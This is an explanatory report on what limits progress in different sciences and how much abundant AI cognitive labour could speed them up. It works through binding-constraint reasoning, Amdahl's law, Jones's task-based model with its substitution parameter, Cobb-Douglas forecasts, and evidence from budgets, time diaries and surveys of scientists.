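# What limits progress in different sciences, and how much cheap cognitive labour would speed them up

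## What does it mean for a science to be limited by theory, instruments or experiments?

Scientific research needs ideas, trained people, instruments, materials, data, computing power, money, time and often permission, and fields differ in which of these they run short of. A mathematician can get a long way with a library and a computer, while a particle physicist with a promising theory may have to wait for somebody to build a larger accelerator. Economists, working scientists and writers on science policy have tried to identify the scarce input in particular fields. The question has become more pressing since AI systems began to take on reasoning, coding and analysis. If AI makes this work abundant, it should greatly speed up the fields that were short of it and have a smaller effect on the rest.

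### The binding constraint

The vocabulary comes from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Velasco, Rodrik and Hausmann (2005) objected to giving poor countries long lists of reforms, many of them aimed at problems that were not holding growth back. They argued that a government should find the constraint that binds most tightly and use its limited political capital to ease it. Santos and Hani apply the method to education in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, and warn that nobody can diagnose one factor without looking at the others. Ghana expanded schooling more than Thailand did after 1970, yet incomes stagnated in Ghana and boomed in Thailand. Schooling is useful, but more of it does little for growth where something else is holding growth back.

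A science's binding constraint is the input, such as theory, instruments or experiments, whose increase would speed progress most, while more of the others would add little. To find it, one would add a unit of each input in turn and hold the rest fixed. An hour of reading and a telescope are hardly comparable units, so in practice the fair comparison is between spending the same amount of money on each. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots doesn't help much.

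DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, describes an imaginary case in which AI agents propose ten thousand compositions for a material that must survive an extreme environment. Simulations cut these to forty, the programme picks six to synthesise, and the instrument schedule has room for two. If the agents doubled the number of proposals, the laboratory would still measure two materials, but with one more instrument slot it would measure three. Instrument time is the limit until there is enough to measure all six, and then synthesis becomes the limit. A field that has no use for more reasoning can still benefit a lot from better reasoning. In this case, smarter agents might pick two better candidates, so the laboratory would learn more from the same two measurements.

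One way to identify the constraint without running the experiment is to look for inputs that are scarce and therefore expensive, as Harvard's Growth Lab does when it applies the method to national economies. Fewer inputs to science have prices (ethics approvals, for example, aren't sold), but queues for them provide much the same information.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, suggests looking back at tasks that machines already do with almost no human effort. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand, but his computer does it in a minute. Economics has not sped up nearly as much. So arithmetic stopped limiting economics some time ago, though the comparison doesn't show what limits it now. Jones builds a formal model of research on this intuition.

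### What a field can run short of

A field is short of theory when it has observations that nobody can explain, or when its members don't know which question to ask next. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) argues that this is the deepest shortage. It separates solving a stated problem from stating it, which means deciding what phenomena a theory has to explain and even what the goal is. On that view, a machine that searches quickly through answers leaves the harder job undone. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) doubts that science is usually short of brilliance. He thinks most scientific problems call for intelligence well short of Einstein's, and he counts routine labour such as data cleaning as a separate bottleneck from insight. This report treats both insight and routine labour as cognitive labour, meaning research work that a person or a machine can do through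 a computer.

Instruments, experimental throughput and data are different limits on a science, though they are easy to confuse. Instruments determine what scientists can observe. Throughput is the number of experiments or measurements a laboratory completes per unit of time, so a field may have an excellent microscope but too few hours on it. Data are the results, and a field can have plenty of them and still lack the kind it needs. Amodei, who once collected data on proteins by mass spectrometry, complains that such measurements are plentiful but noisy, and often don't show which type of cell a protein came from. He says biology lacks data that isolate one effect from the thousands of other things going on in a cell.

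Computing power limits simulation, and it limits AI too, because every call to a model costs money and uses energy. The remaining candidates are human attention and permission. Ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average, according to the literature reviewed in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025). Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists other permissions: biosafety approvals for work with pathogens, controlled access to protected genomic data, and agreements on sharing data and materials that university lawyers pass back and forth for months.

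Writers on science policy now apply the economists' term "binding constraint" to research as a whole. Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* argues that as hypotheses become abundant, the binding constraint shifts towards the capacity to verify them. Whether this holds in a given field depends on how that field checks its hypotheses.

### The steps of a research project

Hebenstreit and colleagues divide a biomedical project into nine tasks, and DeBardeleben divides research in general into eight. Seven steps are enough to compare fields.

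| Step | What researchers do | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Find and weigh what others have published | Cognitive |
| Hypothesise | Pick a question and propose an answer | Cognitive |
| Design | Choose methods, write the protocol, apply for permits | Cognitive, plus waiting for other people's decisions |
| Run | Prepare samples, operate instruments, wait for the outcome | Physical, unless the experiment is itself a computation |
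| Analyse | Clean the data, do the statistics, interpret the result | Cognitive |
| Validate | Check the claim against independent evidence | Cognitive for a proof, physical where the check needs a new measurement |
| Publish | Write up, go through peer review, revise | Cognitive, plus waiting |

Projects rarely go through the stages in the table only once. A researcher goes back to the design when a run fails, and may go back to the reading when a result is odd.

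Hebenstreit and colleagues class only one of the nine tasks in their scheme, carrying out the experiment, as physical. They class ethics approval and peer review as mainly cognitive, which describes the work fairly but is misleading about how long it takes. One study they cite put peer review at 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. A reviewer who read ten times as fast would save less than six hours per round. To shorten the 17 weeks, a journal would have to change how it finds reviewers and how long it leaves manuscripts waiting.

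Fields differ most in how they validate claims. Software can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so the whole process from conjecture to checked proof can run on a computer. A claim about a drug has to be tested in cells, animals and eventually patients. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore predicts that AI will speed up disciplines at different rates, with formal and theoretical ones gaining more at first.

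The contents of each step vary just as widely. Jones compares an economist using American census records with a team designing a cancer drug. The economist needs an idea, official approval, access to a secure data centre, a lot of code and a final disclosure review. The cancer team has to find the mutation, work out the structure and behaviour of the protein involved, find a compound that disrupts it, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. Cheap coding labour would remove much of the economist's work, but the approvals would still be needed. It would affect a smaller share of the cancer team's work.

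### Cost, throughput and cycle time

When people call an experiment "slow", they may mean that it is expensive, that the laboratory completes too few experiments, or that each one takes a long time to give an answer. In a bakery, cost is the money spent on flour and wages for each loaf, and cheaper flour lowers it. Throughput is the number of loaves baked per day, and a second oven raises it. Cycle time is the time from designing one trial to having the result needed to design the next. If the baker is developing a sourdough recipe by baking, tasting and adjusting, and the dough needs a day to rise, her cycle time is at least a day, and more ovens would not shorten the rise.

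Money can relax the first two limits, but not the third when the work is serially dependent, meaning that one step cannot begin until the result of an earlier one is known. Blekhman points to mouse colonies that take many months to breed to the right genotype, and to disease models that give no meaningful results until the animals have aged. With more money, a laboratory can keep more mice, but it cannot make them breed or age faster.

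A little arithmetic shows where cheap thinking enters. If a project needs *n* rounds, one after another, and each round takes *a* months of thinking and *w* months of physical work and waiting, then

total time = *n* × (*a* + *w*).

A project of six rounds, each with one month of thinking and two of waiting, takes 18 months. If the thinking took no time, the project would take 12 months. If better thinking also made two of the rounds unnecessary, it would take eight. Parallel work can also lower *n*, if the researcher can try several options at once instead of in turn. The baker can set out ten doughs tonight with ten different amounts of salt, but she has to wait to make any dough whose recipe depends on tomorrow's tasting.

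Reports of faster laboratories often mix these quantities. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples in parallel and completed 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times faster than a chemist who needs half a day for each. If the machine was always full, each experiment spent about four and a half hours in it, roughly half a working day, so nearly all the gain was in throughput. That helps a chemist with 688 conditions to screen much more than one whose next experiment depends on the result of the last.

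The same authors propose a formula for project length: the time that technology can compress, divided by the acceleration factor, plus the time that it cannot compress. Their hypothetical 36-month biomedical project includes three months of biological waiting that cannot be shortened. If the cognitive work becomes 100 times faster and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, and the three fixed months rise from 8% of the total to 83%. The formula treats the amount of biological waiting as fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that better reasoning would reduce the number of rounds of waiting needed.

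### Five limits on what intelligence can do

Amodei asks what would hold back a very large number of very capable AI systems. He uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much more progress a field makes when better or more reasoning is applied to it, and he names five factors that limit those returns.

1. The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and hardware takes time to build. Experiments often have to follow one another, so a large project may have a minimum duration that no intelligence can reduce.
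2. The need for data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. Greater ingenuity would mostly give them more theories.
3. Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely buys only about ten more days of useful forecast.
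4. Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for good reason. Clinical trials have legal requirements, and Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
5. Physical laws. Nothing outruns light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Theory is missing from this list because Amodei assumes that the machines will supply it. The items also differ in whether anyone can change them. A funder can buy more data and a legislature can shorten an approval process, but complexity and physical law are fixed ceilings on a field, so the test for a binding constraint does not apply to them.

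He then separates the short run from the long run. Over a few months, a biologist may have no alternative to an animal experiment. Over some years, intelligence might develop a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish, build the bigger accelerator, or help to reform the clinical trial system. Amodei expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but expects it to find more and more ways round them, except for physical laws, which are absolute. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, finds even this too cautious, and asks how anyone could become confident that most of these bottlenecks have no way round them. That is a reasonable challenge to any claim that a limit is permanent. It is a weaker challenge to a claim about the next few years, because a way round has to be found, built and tested, and those steps face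 the same kinds of delay.

### Cheap cognitive labour

The premise here, as in DeBardeleben, is that machines become better, faster and cheaper than people at almost all research work that can be done on a computer. This includes reading, hypothesising, designing, coding, analysing, writing, and telling a technician or a robot what to do next. It does not include the technician's manual work, the robot itself, the reagents or the weeks of incubation. The machines' work would be cheap but not free, because computers still use energy and hardware.

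By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, according to preliminary company figures that DeBardeleben reports. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. In biomedicine, Google's Co-Scientist was generating and ranking hypotheses, while human experts still chose which ones to test in the laboratory.

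## How do economists calculate the speed-up from cheaper thinking?

Free thinking would cut the six-round project described earlier from 18 months to 12, which makes it 1.5 times as fast. This is a case of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a fraction *f* of the work goes *S* times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is

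1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*).

As *S* grows, *f*/*S* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − *f*). Duraisamy applies the law to whole fields. He guesses that AI could speed up about 90% of the work in pure mathematics, which gives a ceiling of 10, and about 30% of the work in commercial aviation, which gives about 1.4.

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of tasks. But a laboratory that saved money on analysis could spend it on more experiments, and one with plenty of good analysis could perhaps manage with fewer experiments. To account for either change, economists need a model of how the inputs to research combine.

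### Research as a set of tasks

Jones treats research as a large set of tasks that all contribute to some outcome, which can be as narrow as the structure of one protein or as broad as life expectancy. People can do every task, and machines can do some of them. Machines include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more of it done per dollar than a person would. The laboratory has a fixed budget, takes wages and machine prices as given, and divides its money among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

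To predict what AI will do for a field, one then needs to know the share of tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The last of these is the parameter θ (theta). If *r* is the amount of each task that the laboratory gets done, the rate of progress is proportional to

(average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ).

Mathematicians call this a generalised mean, and θ determines which kind of average it is.

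| θ | Kind of average | Elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − θ) | Average of 1 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | Infinite | 50.5 |
| 0 | Geometric | 1 | 10 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 0.5 | About 2 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 0 | 1 |

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose it is 0.5 and thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments. A laboratory would raise its ratio of thinking to experiments by only about 0.5%, so thinking's share of the budget would shrink. With an elasticity of 1, the ratio would rise by about 1% and the budget shares would stay the same.

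In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) explains the different averages without algebra. Teachers mark exams on the arithmetic mean, so a student who gets 98% of the answers right scores 98%, but a rocket with 98% of its parts working may not fly at all. He also imagines a cancer project in which researchers become infinitely productive at half the tasks and no better at the rest. The harmonic average of one and infinity is two, so the project goes only twice as fast.

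### The ceiling on progress

The talk leaves out the budget, which makes a large difference. Suppose that the tasks that improve account for a share *s* of what the laboratory spends, and that they become λ times as productive. In Jones's model the rate of progress then rises by a factor of

(1 − *s* + *s*λ^(−*b*))^(−1/*b*), where *b* = θ/(θ − 1).

As λ goes to infinity, this approaches (1 − *s*)^(−1/*b*), the most that any improvement in those tasks can achieve. For θ = −1, *b* is ½ and the ceiling is 1/(1 − *s*)², the square of the ceiling in Amdahl's law.

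The speed-up is squared because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks. Suppose half the cancer project's spending went on tasks that are now free. Removing those tasks alone doubles the rate of progress, as in the talk. If the laboratory then spends the saved half of its budget on the remaining tasks, it can do twice as much of each, which doubles the rate again and makes the project four times as fast.

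In American and OECD statistics, labour accounts for about two-thirds of spending on research and development, so Jones sets the machine share at one-third. With θ = −1, he gets the following ceilings.

| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of spending on everything else | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of current machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All current machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
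| All current machine tasks, plus 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All current machine tasks, plus 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

The table includes the first row because "machine tasks" is a loose label for all non-labour spending, including buildings, materials and electricity, and AI will not make equipment such as a centrifuge infinitely productive. If AI can improve only half of this spending, progress speeds up by 44% at most, even with infinite intelligence.

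The same caution applies to the last two rows, and Jones himself says that multiples this large are further out of reach where telescopes and laboratory equipment stay as they are. To apply his formula to that case, suppose that AI takes over 90% of human tasks and is infinitely good at them, but the non-labour third of the budget buys only what it bought before. The unaffected spending is then that third plus one-fifteenth for the remaining human tasks, or 40% of the total, so the ceiling is 1/0.4², or 6.25. If AI takes over 25% of human tasks, the ceiling is 1.44, and even if it takes over all of them, the ceiling is 9. Most of the 225 therefore comes from assuming that the instruments also improve without limit.

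The difference between 4 and 225 also shows why the range of tasks that AI can do matters more in this model than how good it is at each one. Jones calls AI "transformative" if it makes progress ten times as fast. With θ = −1, AI has to take over about half of human research tasks before a tenfold speed-up is possible. At 60% of human tasks, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive, and at 80% only about ten times. Jones applies this to Amodei's picture of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Millions of cheap geniuses would not make progress ten times as fast if people had to do more than half of today's human research tasks away from a computer.

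Automation without any improvement in the machines helps much less. Jones considers a field in which machines perform half the tasks but account for a third of the spending, which implies that they get about four times as much done per dollar as people. If machines with the same advantage took over all the remaining tasks, progress would go 2.25 times as fast. If the machines taking over those tasks were no cheaper than people, progress would not speed up.

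### Where the value of θ comes from

All these figures depend heavily on θ. With θ = −½ instead of −1, the ceiling for all current machine tasks rises from 2.25 to about 3.4, and the 225 becomes 3,375.

The value of −1 comes from research on teams. In *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) measured the citation impact of individual scientists and inventors and of their teams, and estimated which kind of average of the members' individual impact best predicts the team's impact. If one researcher's papers typically get ten citations and another's get two, the arithmetic mean is six, the geometric mean about 4.5 and the harmonic mean about 3.3. If papers by such pairs tend to get about as many citations as the harmonic mean, θ is close to −1, and the team's impact depends more on the weaker member than on the stronger one. Ahmadpoor and Jones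 repeated the analysis for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a negative θ in every one, with about −1 for the median field.

The weakness of these studies is that they varied the people and not the machines. Jones concedes this in a footnote but replies that the same analytic principles apply. The method does apply, but the number may not carry over. We learn little about how well a good analysis makes up for a missing measurement from how well a strong co-author makes up for a weak one. Two chemists can usually cover for each other to some extent, but neither can replace a spectrometer, so bottlenecks between thinking and experiments may be stronger than those within teams. On the other hand, ten cleverly designed experiments can sometimes replace a hundred, so the bottlenecks may instead be weaker.

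The team data could also have another explanation. A senior scientist may keep her best ideas for her strongest collaborators and give safer ones to beginners. Her papers with beginners would then get fewer citations even if the beginners did nothing to hold her back. Citations are also only a rough guide to how far a paper advances a field, because they measure how much attention it gets.

Jones gives two further reasons to think that θ is low. First, research is often sensitive to mistakes, and if failure at a single task ruins the project, θ cannot be above zero. Second, he extends his point about matrix inversion to telescopes and microscopes: progress did not explode when a single task became enormously easier. He cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who points out in her comment on his paper that computing transformed key tasks in particle physics while people went on doing a large share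 of the important work. New tools can also create new tasks for people. The improved tasks in his examples were important, so it is hard to blame the modest results on a poor choice of task. These arguments are good evidence for bottlenecks, but they are not precise enough to show whether θ is −½, −1 or −2.

A more direct test could use a benchmark like PaperBench, which tests AI systems on replicating 20 machine-learning papers and divides the work into 8,316 separately gradable tasks. Jones suggests using such benchmarks to vary the effort put into individual tasks and measure how much the final result suffers. This would give an estimate of θ for machines and tasks, at least in fields where the whole project runs on a computer.

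### A formula without a ceiling

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Their main calculation treats research effort as purely cognitive. To check whether physical limits would change the answer, they combine cognitive labour, *C*, with physical labour and capital, *P*, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

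research effort = *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3.

If cognitive labour grows 100-fold and physical inputs stay the same, research effort grows by a factor of 100^0.7, or about 25. The full version of the function also raises research effort to the power of 0.75 to account for researchers duplicating one another's work, which reduces the factor to about 11. Jones's model has no such discount, so its result is best compared with 25.

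A Cobb-Douglas function has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 (θ = 0). Extra thinking then has diminishing returns, but there is no ceiling on research effort. With the same laboratories, ten thousand times as much thinking gives about 630 times the research effort, and a million times as much gives about 16,000 times. MacAskill and Moorhouse are therefore not very worried about the physical constraint. By their formula, a tenfold rise in the rate of progress takes about 80 times as much cognitive labour if physical inputs are fixed, and about 21 times as much if only thinking matters. They expect AI research effort to grow at least ten-millionfold in the decade after it matches human effort, so needing about four times as much labour makes little difference to their argument. If θ were −1 and physical inputs were fixed, no amount of extra thinking would produce that tenfold rise.

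The two forms differ in how many experiments a laboratory could replace with extra thinking. Suppose it spends 70% of its budget on thinking and 30% on experiments. Under the Cobb-Douglas form, it could cancel 99% of its experiments and keep up its rate of progress by doing about seven times as much thinking. With θ = −1, it could make up for cancelling half of them by doing 75% more thinking, but no amount of thinking would make up for cancelling more than 70%. The Cobb-Douglas result is very hard to believe for a company that tests drugs, but easier to believe for a group whose simulations are nearly as reliable as its measurements. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect good simulations in several fields, but they assume the Cobb-Douglas form and don't estimate it.

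Data on spending cannot show which of the two models is right. Jones shows that the effect of a small improvement on progress depends only on the share of spending that goes to the improved tasks, whatever the value of θ. If that share is 70%, a 1% improvement speeds up progress by about 0.7% in his model, just as it does in the Cobb-Douglas model. Their predictions differ only when the improvement is large, and nobody has yet been able to observe a large improvement in thinking as a whole.

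### How much research labour is thinking?

The exponent of 0.7 comes from US National Science Foundation data, where labour makes up about 70% of spending on research and development. MacAskill and Moorhouse use it as the weight for cognitive labour. But that 70% also includes pay for technicians who prepare samples, staff who look after animals and engineers who keep instruments running. Many people with doctorates also spend much of the day at the bench. Even if an AI planned an experiment perfectly, a person or robot would still have to carry it out.

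MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that cognitive labour is not the same as human labour. They doubt that this should lower the exponent, since AI might also replace some of what laboratories now buy from outside. AI could replace a statistical service or a software licence, but it is less likely to replace most other purchases because, as Jones observes, much non-labour spending goes on structures and materials.

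The correction could be large. If half of a laboratory's payroll pays for hands-on work, thinking accounts for 35% of its spending instead of 70%. Under the Cobb-Douglas form, a hundredfold increase in thinking then gives five times the research effort instead of 25. Even if AI also replaced every dollar of non-labour spending, the cognitive share would reach only 65%. The figure of one half is illustrative, and the true share of hands-on work must be much lower in mathematics than in cell biology. We therefore can't use a single labour share for all of research to work out how much any one field would gain.

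The figure of 225 has the same problem. It applies only if AI takes over 90% of all human research tasks, which in a laboratory science would have to include a great deal of manual work. Cheap cognitive labour would not reach 90% without capable robots.

### One laboratory, three answers

Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million a year, with $700,000 going to cognitive work and $300,000 to experiments. If cognitive work became 100 times cheaper, how much faster would the laboratory make progress?

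- With a Cobb-Douglas function, the answer is 100^0.7, or about 25 times.
- With θ = −1 and a fixed budget that can buy more experiments, it is 1/(0.3 + 0.7/√100)², or about 7.3 times.
- With θ = −1 and a fixed number of experiments, it is 1/(0.3 + 0.7/100), or about 3.3 times.

The last calculation is Amdahl's law with *f* = 0.7 and *S* = 100. How much the three answers differ depends on how cheap thinking gets.

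| Assumption | Thinking 2 times cheaper | Thinking 100 times cheaper | Thinking free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | 1.6 | 25 | No ceiling |
| θ = −1, can buy more experiments | 1.6 | 7.3 | 11 |
| θ = −1, experiments fixed | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

When the cost of thinking halves, all the rows give almost the same speed-up. A laboratory that has become 50 or 60% faster thanks to AI therefore has very little evidence about which row it is in, and an optimist and a sceptic could both cite the result as confirmation.

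The second and third rows use the same θ and differ only in whether the laboratory can spend its savings on more experiments. If it can, it does best by cutting its spending on thinking from $700,000 to about $189,000, which still buys 27 times as much thinking as before because the price has fallen so far. The other $811,000 pays for 2.7 times as many experiments. If the laboratory cannot buy more experiments, it can spend the whole $700,000 on thinking and get 100 times as much, but most of that adds little. With the same number of experiments, 27 times as much thinking would already give a speed-up of about 3.1, and 100 times as much raises it only to 3.3.

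If thinking were free, the laboratory that can buy experiments would spend the full $1 million on them and run 3.3 times as many. Its speed-up has a ceiling of 11 because free thinking contributes a factor of 3.3 and the extra experiments contribute another 3.3. The laboratory with fixed experiments has a ceiling of 3.3, from free thinking alone.

Under the Cobb-Douglas form, this distinction makes no difference. The laboratory would keep splitting its money 70 to 30 however cheap thinking became, so it would have no savings to move and would get a 25-fold speed-up in either case.

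Changing θ has an effect of similar size. With θ = −½, the laboratory would work about 11 times as fast if it could buy more experiments and 7.3 times as fast if it could not. With θ = −2, the figures are 5.2 and 1.8. The cognitive share matters at least as much. If half the payroll pays for hands-on work, so that thinking is 35% of the budget, the 7.3 falls to about 2.1 and the earlier 3.3 to about 1.5. A forecast that gives a single multiple for a field therefore depends on assumptions about all of these factors, stated or not.

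Whether a laboratory can buy more experiments depends on the field and on how much time it has. A chemist can get more reagents within days. No amount of money would get a particle physicist another accelerator this year, though her field might build one over a couple of decades. For her, the third row is a better guide to the next few years and the second row is a better guide to the long run. Neither row accounts for waiting time that money cannot shorten.

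The speed-up can also be smaller for a whole field than for one laboratory. Jones takes prices as given because research and development is only about 3% of the economy. That is reasonable for electricity or office space, but less so for specialised instruments that hardly anyone except laboratories buys. If cheap thinking frees money in every structural biology group at once, they may all try to buy electron microscopes. Until manufacturers can expand, the groups will mostly bid up the price, and each group's gain will be closer to 3.3 than to 7.3.

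## What do budgets, working time and researchers themselves say is scarce?

Applying these models to a real field requires knowing how much of its research is thinking and which inputs its laboratories cannot get more of. Company accounts, surveys of working hours and interviews with scientists all help, though hardly anyone collected them for this purpose.

### Spending on people and equipment

Jones uses a labour share of two-thirds, which comes partly from a survey of research and development in American companies by the Census Bureau and the National Science Foundation. The survey averages over drug makers, chip designers and software firms and leaves out university laboratories, so it doesn't show how much of the budget in a field like astronomy pays for cognitive labour. Hall (2025) examines measures of expenditure shares and their implications in her comment on Jones's paper.

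American statistics also divide research spending among about fourteen broad fields, and the National Science Foundation asks universities what they spend on equipment. Equipment purchases are a poor measure of how much a field depends on instruments, because a spectrometer may work for fifteen years after the university pays for it. Many of the most important instruments also don't belong to the university that uses them. Republic of Science explains that a synchrotron or a top-end microscope costs a great deal to build and little to run, and that no single university would keep it busy, so public agencies and philanthropists usually pay. A chemist who gets free time at such a facility has no instrument cost in her accounts, even if her whole project depends on it.

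In Jones's model, machines do only the tasks at which they cost no more than people, so their share of spending cannot exceed their share of tasks. If they account for a third of the budget, they do at least a third of the tasks, and perhaps many more. When bottlenecks are strong, a task that gets cheaper also takes up less of the budget, so a small share may mean that a task stopped being scarce long ago. For example, observatories once employed rooms full of people to do arithmetic, but arithmetic now makes up very little of a project's spending.

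### Why a cost share is not a marginal return

Jones's rule that a small improvement in an input speeds up progress in proportion to that input's share of costs holds only if the laboratory can buy as much of every input as it likes and has divided its budget as well as possible. The last dollar then buys the same amount of progress whichever input it is spent on, because if a dollar of reagents did more good than a dollar of salary, the laboratory would already have moved the money. Money is therefore the only binding constraint on a laboratory in the model, and the laboratory's accounts cannot show any other.

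Real laboratories cannot buy everything they want. A grant may pay for a postdoc but not a microscope, a committee may allocate the beam time, and the ideal dataset may not exist. Suppose a laboratory would like to spend 1% of its budget on a reagent, but the supplier can deliver only a hundredth of that amount. If θ is −1, research goes at about half the speed it would with the full amount. The reagent now accounts for 0.01% of spending, so by the cost-share rule, 1% more of it would speed up research by 0.0001%. The true gain would be about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times as large.

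An input can also be essential without being a constraint. A cell-culture laboratory would have to stop work if it ran out of gloves, but a second box would not speed up its work while the first is half full.

Spending on something can be low simply because nobody would profit from it. Nolan, introducing an OECD book on AI in science, summarises an essay by Jack Scannell on drug research. Between 1950 and 2010, DNA sequencing, computational chemistry and other tools spread widely or became orders of magnitude cheaper, but the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell roughly a hundredfold. Scannell thinks a key constraint is the lack of good disease models, meaning laboratory systems that mirror a human disease. Companies have little reason to develop them, because once a trial in patients has confirmed the mechanism that a model identified, competitors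 can use that knowledge for free. Low spending on disease models therefore doesn't show that they are worth little to science. The hundredfold fall is weaker evidence that a lack of them holds back drug research, because Scannell also blames competition from the growing stock of cheap generic drugs, and perhaps blames it most.

It would be better to ask directly what more of one input would achieve. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who guessed that ten times the computing power would make the programme about five times as fast. With everything else fixed, each 1% of extra computing power would add about 0.7% to its speed. This is one person's guess about one programme, but it is the kind of number needed for the models.

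Researchers may also use extra resources for something other than working faster. Republic of Science cites work by Boudou and McKeon showing that scientists who get more public computing power take up newer and less popular topics, including some they had never worked on, and broaden their projects. A measure of speed alone would miss much of that benefit.

### How researchers spend their hours

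Salaries pay for manual work as well as thinking, and surveys of working time are the obvious way to separate the two. In *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023) surveyed professors at roughly 150 of the most research-intensive American universities and colleges about how they spend their time and earn their money. They describe the sample as nationally representative and divide it into five groups: engineering and mathematics, the humanities, medicine and health, the natural sciences, and the social sciences.

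These groups are too broad for this question. One includes both mathematicians and engineers, although some engineers spend their days building things. Surveying professors also misses much of the bench work, which students, postdocs and technicians do. And an hour that a professor reports as "research" could have been spent pipetting or reading.

Even a perfect time diary would not give a cost share, because an hour of one person's time costs more than an hour of another's. Take an invented laboratory with these four people:

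| Person | Salary | Share of time at the bench | Cost of bench time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | $200,000 | 10% | $20,000 |
| Postdoc | $70,000 | 50% | $35,000 |
| Postdoc | $70,000 | 50% | $35,000 |
| Technician | $60,000 | 90% | $54,000 |

If everyone in the laboratory works the same hours, bench work accounts for half of their time but only 36% of payroll, and thinking accounts for the rest. Payroll is two-thirds of all spending, so thinking takes up about 43% of the budget, compared with the 33% we would get by counting hours. A standard rate of pay for each field would not correct for this, because Myers and colleagues find that earnings are more unequal within fields than between them.

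In an older, much smaller but more detailed study, Ziker, an anthropologist at Boise State University, asked colleagues to account for their time day by day. According to Pacific Standard's *What Do College Professors Do All Day?*, he recruited 16 professors, not at random, and collected data on 166 days. They worked an average of 61 hours a week, including ten hours at weekends. Inside Higher Ed reports that during the working week they spent 35% of their time on teaching, 17% on meetings and 13% on email, but only 3% on primary research and 2% on manuscripts.

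Those last two figures understate the time the professors spent on research, because they caught up on it at weekends and some of their email was about it. Sixteen volunteers at one university also can't represent professors in general, let alone full-time scientists at a national laboratory or a drug company.

Still, the study suggests that AI could free professors to work at the bench by taking over their chores, an effect the models leave out. The professors spent 5% of a 51-hour working week, or about two and a half hours, on weekday research. Course administration, such as marking and updating web pages, took 11%. If AI did all of that and half of the email, each professor would get back about nine hours a week, several times what they spent on weekday research. If they used some of those hours at the bench, cheap cognitive labour would ease a shortage of labour there without robots.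 The gain would be much smaller for technicians, who have few chores of this kind to give up.

### What scientists ask for when somebody asks them

Time diaries cannot show what researchers would do with tools that nobody has built. Convergent Research, a non-profit that Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded in 2021, tries to identify such tools by asking scientists about them.

Marblestone and Gamick, the founders of Convergent Research, argue in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025) that research institutions neglect medium-sized projects to build shared platforms or datasets. University laboratories generally lack the engineering teams, investors have little reason to pay for something anybody may use, and huge public projects such as the Human Genome Project are rare. They propose focused research organisations, which are non-profit start-ups with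 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20–50 million and three to seven years to remove one particular bottleneck. E11 Bio, for example, is building an imaging system to make mapping the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper.

Their best evidence that a tool can matter this much is DNA sequencing. Over two decades, the cost of reading a million base pairs fell from more than $5,000 to less than a cent, and researchers found many uses for sequencing that its developers hadn't foreseen. But sequencing is a famous success, and judging how often new tools transform a field would also require knowing about the tools that made little difference.

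Convergent Research's *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*, published in April 2025, is a database of research bottlenecks, which it calls gaps. It links each gap to "foundational capabilities" that might fill it, and then to relevant papers and the people and organisations already working on those capabilities. The map covers 20 fields and draws on hundreds of conversations with scientists, technologists and people who build organisations. Convergent warns that it is neither a comprehensive survey nor a ranked list of priorities.

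The entries for chemistry give a fair idea of the contents. Convergent Research's *Chemistry* page lists seven gaps:

- Methods for finding a molecule's structure lose information, and working back from a spectrum to the structure is hard.
- Simulation of molecules has not had the push it needs.
- Many imaging techniques cannot resolve single atoms.
- Knowledge of possible reactions and catalysts is rudimentary, and large datasets on making materials are missing.
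- Chemists cannot yet assemble most polymers to order as they can DNA.
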